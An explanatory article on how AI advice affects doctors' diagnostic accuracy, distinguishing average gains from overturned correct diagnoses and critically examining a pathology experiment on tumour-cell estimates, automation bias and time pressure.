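# When AI advice helps doctors read medical images on average but overturns correct diagnoses

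## How AI advice can raise average accuracy and still cost correct diagnoses

Radiologists diagnose disease from X-rays and scans, pathologists from slides of tissue, dermatologists from the appearance of skin lesions, and endoscopists from video of the inside of the bowel. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do much of this work. A neural network takes in the image and returns a label such as "malignant", a probability of disease, or a map of the regions that contributed most to the result. Usually the doctor sees this output beside the image and makes the decision. According to *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 55 companies offered 119 AI products for radiology by 2020, most of them support tools rather than autonomous ones.

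Experiments often find that doctors read medical images more accurately on average when they see an AI's prediction, but that wrong predictions lead some of them to abandon correct diagnoses.

AI advice can raise average accuracy and still overturn correct diagnoses because radiologists and AI can miss different cancers. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a pilot study, compared radiologists with an AI on 10 cancers and 20 normal cases. In one of the cancer cases, 62.9% of the radiologists gave the correct answer, but the AI gave a probability score of 0.087, close to the bottom of the scale. A radiologist who had found this cancer and then saw that score might keep her diagnosis, or she might decide that the specks were harmless and send the patient home. The AI could help her on other images,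 since most of the radiologists missed three cancers on which the AI did not do badly.

A doctor's judgement before she sees the AI's prediction is the unaided diagnosis, and her judgement afterwards is the assisted diagnosis. Researchers score both against a reference standard, which is the answer they treat as true, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's verdict. A harmful switch is a correct unaided diagnosis that becomes wrong after wrong AI advice, and a helpful switch is a wrong one that becomes correct after correct advice. In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) tested two older diagnostic programs and found that clinicians sometimes dropped a correct diagnosis after consulting them. They called these cases "negative consultations", a name still in use.

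### Assisted gain and complementarity

An assisted gain means that doctors are more accurate with the AI than without it. Complementarity is a harder test, because the assisted doctors must beat the AI alone as well. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of loss, a measure of error over a set of cases:

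loss of doctor with AI < the smaller of (loss of doctor alone, loss of AI alone)

They add that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who carried out a meta-analysis of human-AI combinations, call the same thing human-AI synergy.

AI assistance can easily make doctors more accurate without producing complementarity. For example, if doctors are right in 75% of cases unaided and 84% with advice from an AI that is right in 90%, they gain nine percentage points. But a hospital that always accepted the AI's answer would make fewer mistakes.

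Something similar happens in practice. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* covers 1,143 cases in which radiologists looking for fractures could use an AI as they saw fit. The AI alone was right in 94.1% of the cases, and the radiologists with access to it were right in 93.4%. They missed 57 fractures that the AI had detected and found 37 that it had missed. When the researchers counted by patient instead of by fracture, both scored 96.5%. The radiologists therefore did not reach complementarity, regardless of how they would have scored without the AI.

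Both terms are yes-or-no judgments about overall performance, so they leave out a lot of detail. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a tiny improvement satisfies complementarity as fully as a large one, that a poor doctor and a poor AI can satisfy it by doing slightly less badly together, and that an overall gain can hide a loss in some subgroup of patients. An overall gain can also hide correct diagnoses that doctors abandoned after seeing the AI's advice.

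### Four outcomes for every case

To find the correct diagnoses that AI advice overturned, one has to compare the diagnoses made with and without it, case by case. Each diagnosis is either right or wrong, so each case has four possible outcomes. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* gives figures for all four, from 500 cases that radiologists diagnosed with and without the language model DeepSeek-R1. The model worked from the written findings of brain MRI scans rather than the images, but the outcomes are counted the same way.

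| | Assisted diagnosis right | Assisted diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaided diagnosis right** | 362 | 24 (lost) |
| **Unaided diagnosis wrong** | 104 (recovered) | 10 |

Unaided, the radiologists were right in 362 + 24 = 386 of the 500 cases, or 77.2%. With AI advice, they were right in 362 + 104 = 466, or 93.2%. The 362 cases they got right both times cancel, so the improvement of 16 points is the 104 recovered diagnoses minus the 24 lost ones, divided by 500. In any such table, the change in accuracy depends only on the two cells where the diagnosis changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

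Those two cells contain only switches caused by the AI's advice, whether helpful or harmful, if the advice is the only thing that differs between the two readings. But a doctor who looks at the same image twice will sometimes answer differently for reasons unrelated to the AI, and she can even drop a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

A modest net change may also hide many changes in both directions. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, split the table further by whether the patient has the disease, and fill it with invented but plausible figures for cancer reading. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. With the AI, the doctor finds 25 cancers she would have missed alone, but misses 10 she would have found. Among the 800 healthy patients, she avoids 90 false alarms but raises 70 new ones. Sensitivity (the share of cancers found) rises from 72.5% to 80%,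 and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) from 77.5% to 80%. Overall, the doctor gains 115 correct diagnoses and loses 80, a net gain of 35.

### Two readers, one AI

The number of switches depends on how often doctor and AI disagree, and on what the doctor does when they disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, put both into one equation. Let pH be the accuracy of the expert and pAI that of the AI. Take-up of correct advice is the share of disagreements in which the expert adopts the AI's answer, counting only cases where the AI is right; take-up of wrong advice is the same share where the AI is wrong. Berger and colleagues assume that expert and AI make their errors independently, and that an expert who already agrees with the AI does not change her mind. For a diagnosis with two possible answers, an assisted expert then ends up right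 in three situations:

- expert and AI are both right: pH × pAI
- the expert is right, the AI is wrong, and she rejects its advice: pH × (1 − pAI) × (1 − take-up of wrong advice)
- the expert is wrong, the AI is right, and she accepts its advice: (1 − pH) × pAI × take-up of correct advice

Adding these up gives the assisted accuracy. Subtracting the unaided accuracy, pH, leaves

change = (1 − pH) × pAI × take-up of correct advice − pH × (1 − pAI) × take-up of wrong advice

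Helpful switches stand before the minus sign and harmful switches after it.

Suppose an AI is 85% accurate and two readers use its advice. When the AI disagrees with them, each reader adopts its advice 50% of the time if it is correct and 20% of the time if it is wrong. Without the AI, one reader is right in 60% of cases and the other in 95%.

| Share of all cases (%) | 60% reader | 95% reader |
|---|---|---|
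| Reader wrong, AI right | 34.00 | 4.25 |
| Helpful switches (50% of these) | 17.00 | 2.13 |
| Reader right, AI wrong | 9.00 | 14.25 |
| Harmful switches (20% of these) | 1.80 | 2.85 |
| Change in accuracy | +15.2 | −0.7 |
| Assisted accuracy | 75.2 | 94.3 |

The weaker reader gains 15.2 points and the stronger one loses 0.7, so their average rises by 7.2 points, from 77.5% to 84.7%. An experiment that reported only the average would show a clear gain from AI assistance. That result would still fall just short of complementarity, because the AI alone reaches 85%.

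The stronger reader has few errors for the AI to correct and many correct diagnoses to lose, though she is no more likely than the weaker reader to accept bad advice. An AI can still help a reader who is more accurate than it is, because the readers accept good advice more readily than bad. With these take-up rates, an AI that is right in 85% of cases improves the accuracy of any reader whose unaided accuracy is below about 93.4%. A reader who is right in 90% of cases unaided would rise to about 91.6%.

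That depends on how well readers tell good advice from bad, and people in studies did this less well than the readers in the example. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements. Four covered skin and colon diagnosis, and the rest covered tasks such as spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the advice, they took it up 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% if it was wrong. With those rates and the same 85% accurate AI, the break-even point falls to about 90.6%.

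Studies of real images show that doctors are often right when they disagree with AI. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a comparison of readers in Singapore, junior residents were right in about 33% of their disagreements with the AI, senior residents in 37%, and consultants in 45%. A consultant who always deferred to the AI would therefore lose a correct answer in nearly half of those disagreements. Doctors were right far more often in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which tested an AI on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a condition that makes bones brittle. Five or more radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them.

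Independence of errors is a convenient assumption and often a false one. A faint lesion is hard for everybody. In the pooled data of Berger and colleagues the AI was right in 77% of cases; it was right against a wrong human in 21% and wrong against a right human in 13%. It follows that human and AI were both wrong in about 10% of cases, where independent errors at the same accuracies would give about 7%. (The mammogram pilot found less overlap: only one of its 30 cases defeated both the AI and most of the radiologists, roughly what chance would produce.)

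When errors overlap, the products in the formula have to give way to the measured shares of disagreement:

change = share of cases with expert wrong and AI right × take-up of correct advice − share with expert right and AI wrong × take-up of wrong advice

If a reader and an AI are both wrong in more cases while their individual accuracies stay the same, the reader has fewer chances to make a helpful switch and equally fewer to make a harmful one. Her accuracy with AI advice then falls, even though she makes fewer harmful switches, as long as she follows correct advice more often than incorrect advice. Suppose the 95% reader and the AI are both wrong in 3% of cases, rather than the 0.75% expected if their errors were independent. Her harmful switches fall from 2.85% to 2.4% of cases, but her helpful switches fall by more, from 2.13% to 1%, so the advice lowers her accuracy by 1.4 points instead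 of 0.7.

### Three meanings of harm

The claim that AI advice harms diagnosis may mean that a doctor changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, that the doctor became less accurate overall, or that a patient had a worse outcome. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) formally defines a lost diagnosis as counterfactual harm, which occurs when an expert who is right alone would have been wrong with the system. Data alone cannot show when this happens, because nobody can diagnose the same case for the first time both with and without AI. The paper therefore adds an assumption. It studies systems that narrow the possible answers to a short list and make the expert choose from it, and it assumes that shortening a list never turns a success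 into a failure if the list still contains the right answer. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when the expert was right alone and the list leaves out the right answer. Using human predictions from two earlier experiments, the paper finds a trade-off between average accuracy and harm, and it proposes that designers set a ceiling on harm in advance.

AI advice lowers a reader's overall accuracy only if it leads her to change more diagnoses from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The 60% reader in the example gives up correct diagnoses in 1.8% of cases but is still far more accurate with the AI. The 95% reader is the one who risks becoming less accurate overall.

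The harm to a patient depends on the kind of error and what doctors do next, but a missed cancer and a false alarm lower accuracy equally. Agarwal and colleagues weight the two errors separately in their model, so that a doctor acts when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should act once the odds exceed 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. With that weighting, an AI that prevents three false alarms and causes one missed cancer raises accuracy by a net two cases but leaves patients as a group worse off.

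The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. Pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in a sample, partly to judge whether a genetic test on it will be reliable. If they overestimate the share in a sample with too few tumour cells, the result may be a false-negative test and misguided treatment, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). An underestimate generally does less damage.

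Hospitals have another reason to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Lehner and Yeo observe that a missed cancer prompts a review, which may show that the doctor would have found it without the AI, whereas hardly anyone investigates a correct diagnosis. In their worked example, the chance that the AI's role is discovered is 80% when it causes a doctor to miss a cancer and 1% when it leads a doctor to find one. Counting only diagnostic outcomes, the AI more than doubles the expected value to the hospital, from 0.18 to 0.40 on their scale. Once they add the consequences of blame and credit, the value drops to 0.15, which is lower than without the AI. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the large penalty they assign to an AI-related miss. Still, the example shows how a clinic could rationally reject a tool that helps most of its patients.

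### Two definitions of automation bias

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its quality warrants. Researchers measure it in two ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same doctor.

One way is to count harmful switches, as Rosbach and colleagues do, following a proposal by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) in *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on health care. These are cases in which the unaided judgement was correct but the AI's prediction and the assisted judgement were both wrong. Rosbach and colleagues divide their number by all assisted readings, but the rate depends heavily on the denominator. The 95% reader in the example makes harmful switches in 2.85% of all her readings, but in 20% of the cases where she was right and the AI contradicted her. A low rate across all readings may therefore mean that doctors resist bad advice, or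 only that they rarely received it.

Agarwal and colleagues define the bias by weight instead. They compare how strongly a doctor responds to the AI with how strongly she responds to her own evidence:

log of assisted odds = b × log of the AI's evidence + d × log of unaided odds

The odds are the odds that the disease is present. The AI's evidence is how many times likelier its output is when the disease is present than when it is absent, given what the doctor already knows. A doctor who combines everything correctly has b = d = 1. If b is greater than d, she over-weights the AI relative to her own evidence, which is automation bias. If b is less than d, she under-weights it, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They found neglect among their radiologists, and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations,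 found it too.

A doctor can show automation neglect and still make harmful switches. Suppose a patient has the disease and the doctor, unaided, puts the probability at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The AI gets the case wrong, giving an output that is nine times more likely for a healthy patient than for one with the disease. A doctor who gave this output its full weight would divide her odds by nine, lowering the probability to about 14%. One who gave it half its weight on the logarithmic scale (b = 0.5, d = 1) would divide them by three, lowering it to 33%. If both doctors call the disease present only above 50%, both drop a correct diagnosis. Both have then shown automation bias under the counting definition, but under the weighting definition the first reasoned correctly and the second trusted the AI too little.

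The number of times a doctor gives up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one measures the harm done, but it cannot establish on its own that she relied on the AI too much. She can lose some correct diagnoses by sensibly following advice that is usually right, while a doctor who follows the AI blindly will lose none in a study where the AI is never wrong.

### How studies compare unaided and assisted diagnoses

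Three study designs are common. In the first, the same doctor reads each case with and without AI, with a washout of some weeks between readings so that she forgets the case. Often this is a crossover, in which half the doctors start with the AI and half without it, as in the randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found crossovers in 12 studies, 41.4% of those it covered, with washouts from a few hours to two months. In the second design, the doctor gives an answer, sees the AI's output at once and may revise. The six radiologists in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* read every chest X-ray this way. In the third, separate groups of doctors read with and without the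 AI. Results from the first design can be affected by memory of the case and by judgement drifting over the washout, those from the second by the effect of a second look, and those from the third by differences between the doctors in each group.

Researchers can see an individual diagnosis change only in studies that record two answers from the same doctor. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, recorded answers before and after AI feedback, so it can separate the benefit of the feedback from the harm. Students became 4.4 points more accurate overall, gaining 13.0 points on images where the AI was right and losing 9.6 where it was wrong.

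When separate groups of doctors read images with and without AI, researchers have to infer take-up from percentages. Berger and colleagues take the share of unaided doctors who disagree with the AI on a case, subtract the share of assisted doctors who disagree, and divide the difference by the unaided share. If 40% of the unaided group disagree with the AI and 30% of the assisted group do, take-up is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. They average the results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. This estimates take-up for the group but can't show which doctors changed their minds.

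## Pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues collected two estimates from every pathologist for every image, one without AI and one with it, to see which judgements changed. With the AI, estimates were closer to the truth on average. But when the AI led pathologists to move an estimate across the threshold that decides whether a sample suits a DNA test, the change was wrong somewhat more often than right.

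### The task and the 25% threshold

Before a laboratory looks for mutations in a tumour, a pathologist estimates what share of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. The others may be immune cells, connective tissue or healthy lining. Counting every cell would be more accurate but too slow for routine work, so the pathologist judges the percentage by eye from a stained slice.

The percentage refers to the number of cells, not the area they cover. The two can differ considerably because immune cells are much smaller than the cells from which most cancers grow. In the magazine CAP Today, Rice describes a lung cancer sample that reaches 20% tumour by area but not by cell count. Of the 57 laboratories in Rice's article, 28% went by area.

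DNA from healthy cells dilutes the tumour DNA in a sample, which makes mutations harder to detect. If every tumour cell has a mutation in one of its two copies of a gene, a sample with 40% tumour cells has the mutation in 20% of its copies, and a sample with 10% tumour cells has it in only 5%. Sanger sequencing reads all the copies at once, so it can miss a mutation present in a small fraction of them. According to *Expert opinion on NSCLC small specimen biomarker testing*, Sanger sequencing needs at least 20–30% tumour cells, while next-generation sequencing, which reads many DNA fragments separately, needs about 10%. A negative result is inconclusive if the sample falls below the minimum for the method used.

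Rosbach and colleagues took 25% as the minimum share of tumour cells for direct sequencing. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference standard, which came from cell-by-cell annotations that at least one expert pathologist had reviewed.

Overestimating the share of tumour cells can lead to a false-negative test, and underestimating it may put the patient through an unnecessary repeat biopsy, according to *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis*. In that study, for one field of cells near the threshold, with a true share of 11–20%, one observer chose 0–10% and two others chose 21–50%. In *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists* (2014), pathologists wrongly judged in 27 of 72 observations (38%) that there were enough tumour cells.

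Not every laboratory would act on a 25% threshold. The one in *A Challenging Correlation between Tumor Cellularity and Somatic Variant Allele Fraction* tests every tumour sample, whatever the estimated share of tumour cells, using a test that can find a mutation in as few as 2% of gene copies. It would still test a sample if the estimate slipped from 30% to 20%, although that change could affect what happens to the sample in a laboratory that relies on direct sequencing.

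### Two readings, two weeks apart

Twenty-eight people completed the experiment: 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician who works with tissue samples. Fifteen had more than 15 years of experience. Each estimated the tumour share in 20 image patches without AI, then repeated the task on the same patches with AI after a two-week washout. They used a web page on their own computers, had no clinical information about the patients, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after every estimate.

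The AI was a real cell detector that Rosbach and colleagues trained on a single set of breast cancer images. It marks cells as tumour or non-tumour and calculates the percentage of tumour cells from the counts. Most of the patches came from two other collections, one of breast and one of colorectal cancer, and differed from the training images in staining and magnification. The detector's estimates were highly accurate on about half the patches and far too high or too low on the rest. Readers saw the estimated percentage and the tumour cell and non-tumour cell that the detector had identified most confidently. They could also switch on coloured dots over all the detected cells to check the percentage against the tissue.

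On half the patches in each round, participants worked against a 10-second countdown. According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, the researchers first calculated that thinking and typing would take about seven seconds. Pilot participants found that too short, so the researchers used the average time of the fastest pilot participant instead. The image blurred after three-quarters of the countdown. Participants could still answer after the countdown ended, so every patch received an estimate.

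The study randomised whether participants began each round with or without the countdown, and which set of ten patches they began with. But everyone read without the AI first, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Some estimates would also have changed on a second reading even without advice.

### Smaller errors, more harmful switches than helpful ones

Rosbach and colleagues measured accuracy as the average distance, in percentage points, between the estimate and the reference standard.

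| | Error without AI | Error with AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.55 | 11.74 | 1.81 |
| 10-second countdown | 15.29 | 12.23 | 3.06 |

The overall improvement with AI was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The AI appears to have helped more under the countdown, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.46). The article doesn't report the average error for the AI alone, so it is unclear whether the pathologists achieved complementarity or only an assisted gain. Some pathologists consistently did better than the AI, and others did worse.

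Swiss pathologists improved more on the same task. In *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction* (Frei, Oberson and colleagues, 2023), 69 pathologists estimated the tumour share in ten image regions, first without AI and then with an AI's percentage and markings. The spread of their estimates around the true share fell from 9.9 to 5.8 points. Agreement between pathologists, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.80 to 0.93.

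The AI advice looks less helpful when estimates are judged by whether they fall on the correct side of the 25% threshold for enough tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 assisted readings, a participant's unaided estimate was on the opposite side of the threshold from the AI's, and the participant switched to the AI's side. Of these switches, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 overturned a correct one, a net loss of nine correct answers, or 1.6% of all assisted readings.

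The average error can fall at the same time because any improvement in an estimate lowers it, whereas a switch happens only when an estimate crosses 25%. Three invented patches illustrate this. In each, the pathologist's final estimate is halfway between her unaided estimate and the AI's.

| | True share | Unaided | AI | Assisted | Unaided error | Assisted error | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
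| Patch A | 70 | 50 | 74 | 62 | 20 | 8 | none |
| Patch B | 40 | 36 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 | harmful |
| Patch C | 10 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 6 | none |

Her average error falls from 12.7 to 11.3 points, yet her only switch is harmful. On patches A and C, the AI corrects large errors that had not put her on the wrong side of the threshold. On patch B she was nearly right, but the AI's bad estimate moves her to the wrong side. If the laboratory needed only 10% tumour cells, patch B would not count as a switch, so the balance of 29 to 38 is specific to the 25% threshold and might differ at another.

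The harmful switches in the experiment left estimates 23.6 points from the truth on average, about twice the average error of all assisted readings.

Even so, the evidence that harmful switches outnumber helpful ones is weak. If both kinds were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 29 would occur about one time in three. That calculation treats the 67 switches as independent, but they came from 28 people looking at the same 20 patches, and one misleading prediction could have produced many of them. The experiment shows that harmful switches can be about as common as helpful ones while the average error falls, but not which kind would be more common with other patches. Rosbach and colleagues also do not divide the 38 harmful switches into overestimates and underestimates, so the likely harm to patients is unknown.

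### What 7% is a percentage of

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, meaning that pathologists gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 38 of the 560 assisted readings. Pathologists switched towards the AI 67 times in total, so 57% of those switches were mistakes.

The 7% does not show how often the pathologists accepted wrong advice, because that rate depends on how many readings had the pathologist right and the AI wrong. The article and its appendix do not give this number, though it could be counted from the participants' answers in the supplement. The same 7% would mean that pathologists gave up a correct answer in 63% of such readings if there were 60 of them, but in 16% if there were 240.

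The AI performed poorly on half the patches, but a large error can still be on the correct side of the threshold, as a prediction of 50% would be for a patch with 80% tumour cells. Each patch that the AI put on the wrong side gave at most 28 chances for a harmful switch, and fewer if some pathologists had already got it wrong by themselves.

The same gap weakens Rosbach and colleagues' conclusion that pathologists were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them. They infer this from the small number of switches, but 67 switches would suggest reluctance if there had been 300 contradictions and compliance if there had been 80. They also take the 7% rate as a sign that the bias is robust across medical specialties, because it lies within the 6–11% range in the earlier review by Goddard and colleagues. But most of the studies behind that range did not involve images, and the rates could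 be similar even if readiness to follow bad advice differed considerably.

People who repeat the 7% figure can leave out what it is a percentage of. In April 2026, the trade magazine The Pathologist quoted a report that describes the 7% as "real patients receiving wrong answers". The 560 readings came from 28 people looking at 20 images from public datasets, and no patient's treatment depended on them. The AI also performed poorly on half the images, so a better-tested system would give pathologists fewer wrong predictions to follow.

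### How far the estimates moved

A switch is a yes-or-no event, but tumour share is a number, and a pathologist can move part of the way towards the AI. The weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 20% and she ends at 30%, she has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if she stays at 40% and 1 if she adopts the AI's 20%. It is −0.25 if she ends at 45%, because she has moved away from the AI's estimate. If she ends at 10%, she has moved past that estimate and the weight is 1.5. The weight is undefined when the AI's estimate equals her initial one, because the formula then divides by zero.

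To keep the results between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a normalised form:

normalised weight = distance from initial to final ÷ (distance from final to advice + distance from initial to final)

For the pathologist who ends at 30%, this again gives 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. For the one who moves away from the advice to 45%, it gives 5 ÷ (25 + 5) = 0.17, so she gets a positive score for reliance even though she did not follow the advice. If the AI's estimate is the same as the pathologist's first one, any change at the second reading gives exactly 0.5. The experiment's average of 0.51 could therefore arise partly from people giving slightly different answers two weeks apart.

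The researchers also fitted a regression, which estimates how much the assisted estimate changes with each of the two numbers behind it:

assisted estimate = constant + 0.55 × own unaided estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

Ignoring the constant, a pathologist whose own estimate was 40% and who sees 20% from the AI would answer about 31%. The regression does not count movement away from the advice as influence, so it is the better evidence that the AI's number mattered. However, the pathologist and the AI look at the same tissue. If her first estimate was unusually far off, a fresh look will tend to bring her closer to the truth, and often closer to the AI as well, so the regression would give the AI some weight even if nobody had seen its number. A group that read the patches twice without AI would have shown how large this effect is.

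### Anchoring or sensible averaging

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight of 0.44 as moderate anchoring. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, describes the classic anchoring experiments, in which people consider a "more or less random number" and their later estimates lean towards it. Such a number deserves no weight, so any influence it has is a mistake. But a cell detector's estimate carries information, and a pathologist who ignored it would often be less accurate.

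How much weight it deserves depends on how accurate the two estimates are. If their errors are independent and neither leans systematically high or low, the weight that makes the combined error smallest is

best weight for the AI = (expert's error)² ÷ [(expert's error)² + (AI's error)²]

where "error" means the typical size of each one's mistakes (strictly, their standard deviation). If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the expert is typically off by 15 points and the AI by 20, it is 225 ÷ 625, or 0.36. A weight of 0.44 would be ideal for an AI whose errors were about 13% larger than the pathologist's. In the experiment, the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the pathologist's in 297 readings and further away in 234. By that count the two were roughly equal, although the AI's worst errors may have been larger.

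A weight near one half is therefore not evidence of bias by itself. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge this, citing research that finds it rational to give about half the weight to good, independent advice. They then conclude that the pathologists leaned heavily on the AI because people in other experiments typically give advice a weight of 30%. But that figure describes typical behaviour, and researchers in the same literature consider it too low.

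Rosbach and colleagues' better argument is that pathologists could not fully disregard inaccurate suggestions. Pathologists still gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the truth than their own, compared with 0.74 when it was closer. But they could fully disregard inaccurate suggestions only if they knew which ones were inaccurate. They could look for misplaced dots on the tissue, but they did not have the reference standard, and someone who cannot tell good advice from bad should give both the same weight.

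The difference between 0.74 and 0.30 suggests that the pathologists could tell better advice from worse to some extent, but it probably exaggerates how well. Suppose the true share is 50% and a pathologist who usually answers about 45% happens to answer 30% the first time. An AI estimate of 48% then counts as better advice, and if she returns to her usual 45% in the second round, she seems to have moved most of the way to the AI's estimate. Had she first answered 49%, the same AI estimate would have counted as worse advice. Sorting the readings by how good the first estimate was therefore builds some of the contrast into the result.

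It is also unclear whether the process is anchoring at all. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, a critique of another experiment on AI advice and time, Collins observes that people may start from the AI's answer and adjust too little, or may defer to it unless they see a clear reason not to. The two look the same if the only observable result is how often people disagree with the AI. In the pathology experiment, participants saw the AI's number two weeks after making their unaided estimate. Many had probably forgotten that estimate, so they may have started from the AI's number, a fresh look at the tissue, or both. A regression on the three numbers cannot separate these possibilities.

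A more direct test would compare the 0.44 weight that the pathologists gave the AI with the fixed weight that would have produced the smallest error across the 560 readings, which could be calculated from the participants' data. If the best weight were 0.2, they relied on the AI too much, whereas 0.6 would mean they relied on it too little. They would have made harmful switches in either case, because even the best fixed weight sometimes moves a good estimate towards a bad one, as it does on patch B.

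### Errors that the AI confirms

Counting switches misses some harm. If a pathologist and the AI err in the same direction, she stays wrong, perhaps with more confidence. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* looks for this false confirmation in readings where both the unaided and the assisted estimates were more than five points off. The AI's advice had a weight of 0.60 when it was within 15 points of the unaided estimate and erred in the same direction, and 0.43 when it was more than 15 points away. Average confidence was 3.87 out of 5 in the first group and 3.24 in the second.

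The paper attributes the difference in weight to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. The numbers are too imprecise to support that conclusion. When two estimates are close together, it is hard to determine by regression which one the final answer followed. The standard error of the 0.60 is 0.17, and the gap between 0.60 and 0.43 is about as large as its margin of error, so it could be due to chance. The difference in confidence is easier to accept, but it need not reflect bias either. Agreement between two observers is normally a reason to be more confident, and the pathologists could not have known that they had been selected for being wrong.

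### What the countdown changed

Under the countdown, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the pathologist's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The normalised weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant change (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure strains mental resources, so that people rely on the AI to save effort.

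But the pathologists also had good reason to rely more on the AI under the countdown. When they worked without AI, the countdown increased their average error from 13.55 to 15.29 points, but it did not affect the AI's predictions. If the AI was as accurate as the pathologists were without a countdown, then by the formula above, the best weight to give its advice was 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. The observed rise of 0.07 is close to that difference of 0.06, so the pathologists may have been responding sensibly to having seen less of the image.

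Harmful switches were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 readings in each condition. In the readings with harmful switches, the pathologists' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases on each side and errors that varied widely, a gap that large would appear by chance in nearly one comparison in five, so the result is more a reason to run a larger study than a finding.

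The 2024 analysis reached a seemingly more hopeful conclusion, that time pressure weakens confirmation bias, but this finding may reflect the same increase in reliance on the AI. The analysis measured how far the unaided and assisted estimates were from the AI's. The slope relating the assisted distance to the unaided one fell from 0.65 to 0.56 under the countdown. Always moving 35% of the way to the AI's estimate would give a slope of 0.65, and moving 44% of the way would give 0.56.

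Experiments outside pathology do not resolve the question. In those that Rosbach and colleagues review, some people depended more on automation when time was short and others less. People who predicted students' performance with an AI found it harder to move away from its answer under time pressure, but time pressure did not significantly affect anchoring in a study of consumers' price judgements. A countdown also imperfectly reproduces the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of samples waiting. Pathologists there can spend longer on a difficult slide by hurrying through an easy one, which a separate timer for each image does not allow.

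### Experience and confidence

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted them into four groups, from under five years of experience to more than 15, and the normalised weight of advice fell by 0.06 with each step up. For two pathologists who report the same confidence, the model predicts a difference of 0.18 between the least and the most experienced groups, for instance 0.66 against 0.48. Only two participants had less than five years of experience and only three had between 10 and 15, so the estimate comes mainly from comparing the other two groups, which had eight and 15 people.

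An experienced pathologist who relies less on AI advice could avoid harmful switches but also miss helpful ones. The normalised weight does not distinguish good advice from bad, and the article does not break the 67 switches down by experience. The reported results therefore don't show whether the senior pathologists were better at rejecting wrong predictions or just less inclined to follow any prediction.

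Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimate tended to move less towards the advice. Each extra point of confidence went with a weight of advice 0.03 lower, a relation of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.050). Confidence in the assisted estimate showed the opposite relation, with a weight 0.08 higher for each extra point.

The second relation is harder to interpret, because participants rated their confidence after giving the assisted estimate. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI rely on it more. It is at least as plausible that pathologists feel surer because their estimate ended up close to the AI's. Average confidence rose with the AI from 3.30 to 3.64 in their study, and from 3.67 to 4.17 in the study by Frei and colleagues. Estimates also became more accurate on average in both studies, so some of the added confidence was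 justified, though not in the readings where the AI had confirmed a mistake.

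## A lung pathology trial in which the AI was rarely wrong

PulmoFoundation, an AI that classifies lung tissue, was wrong on only 15 of the 658 cases in a trial with eight pathologists, whereas the cell detector that Rosbach and colleagues showed to pathologists performed poorly on about half the images. The eight pathologists were right in 91.7% of readings with the AI and 83.2% without it, and very few of their correct diagnoses became wrong. But when a pathologist had been right and the AI was wrong, the pathologist ended up with the AI's answer about one time in three.

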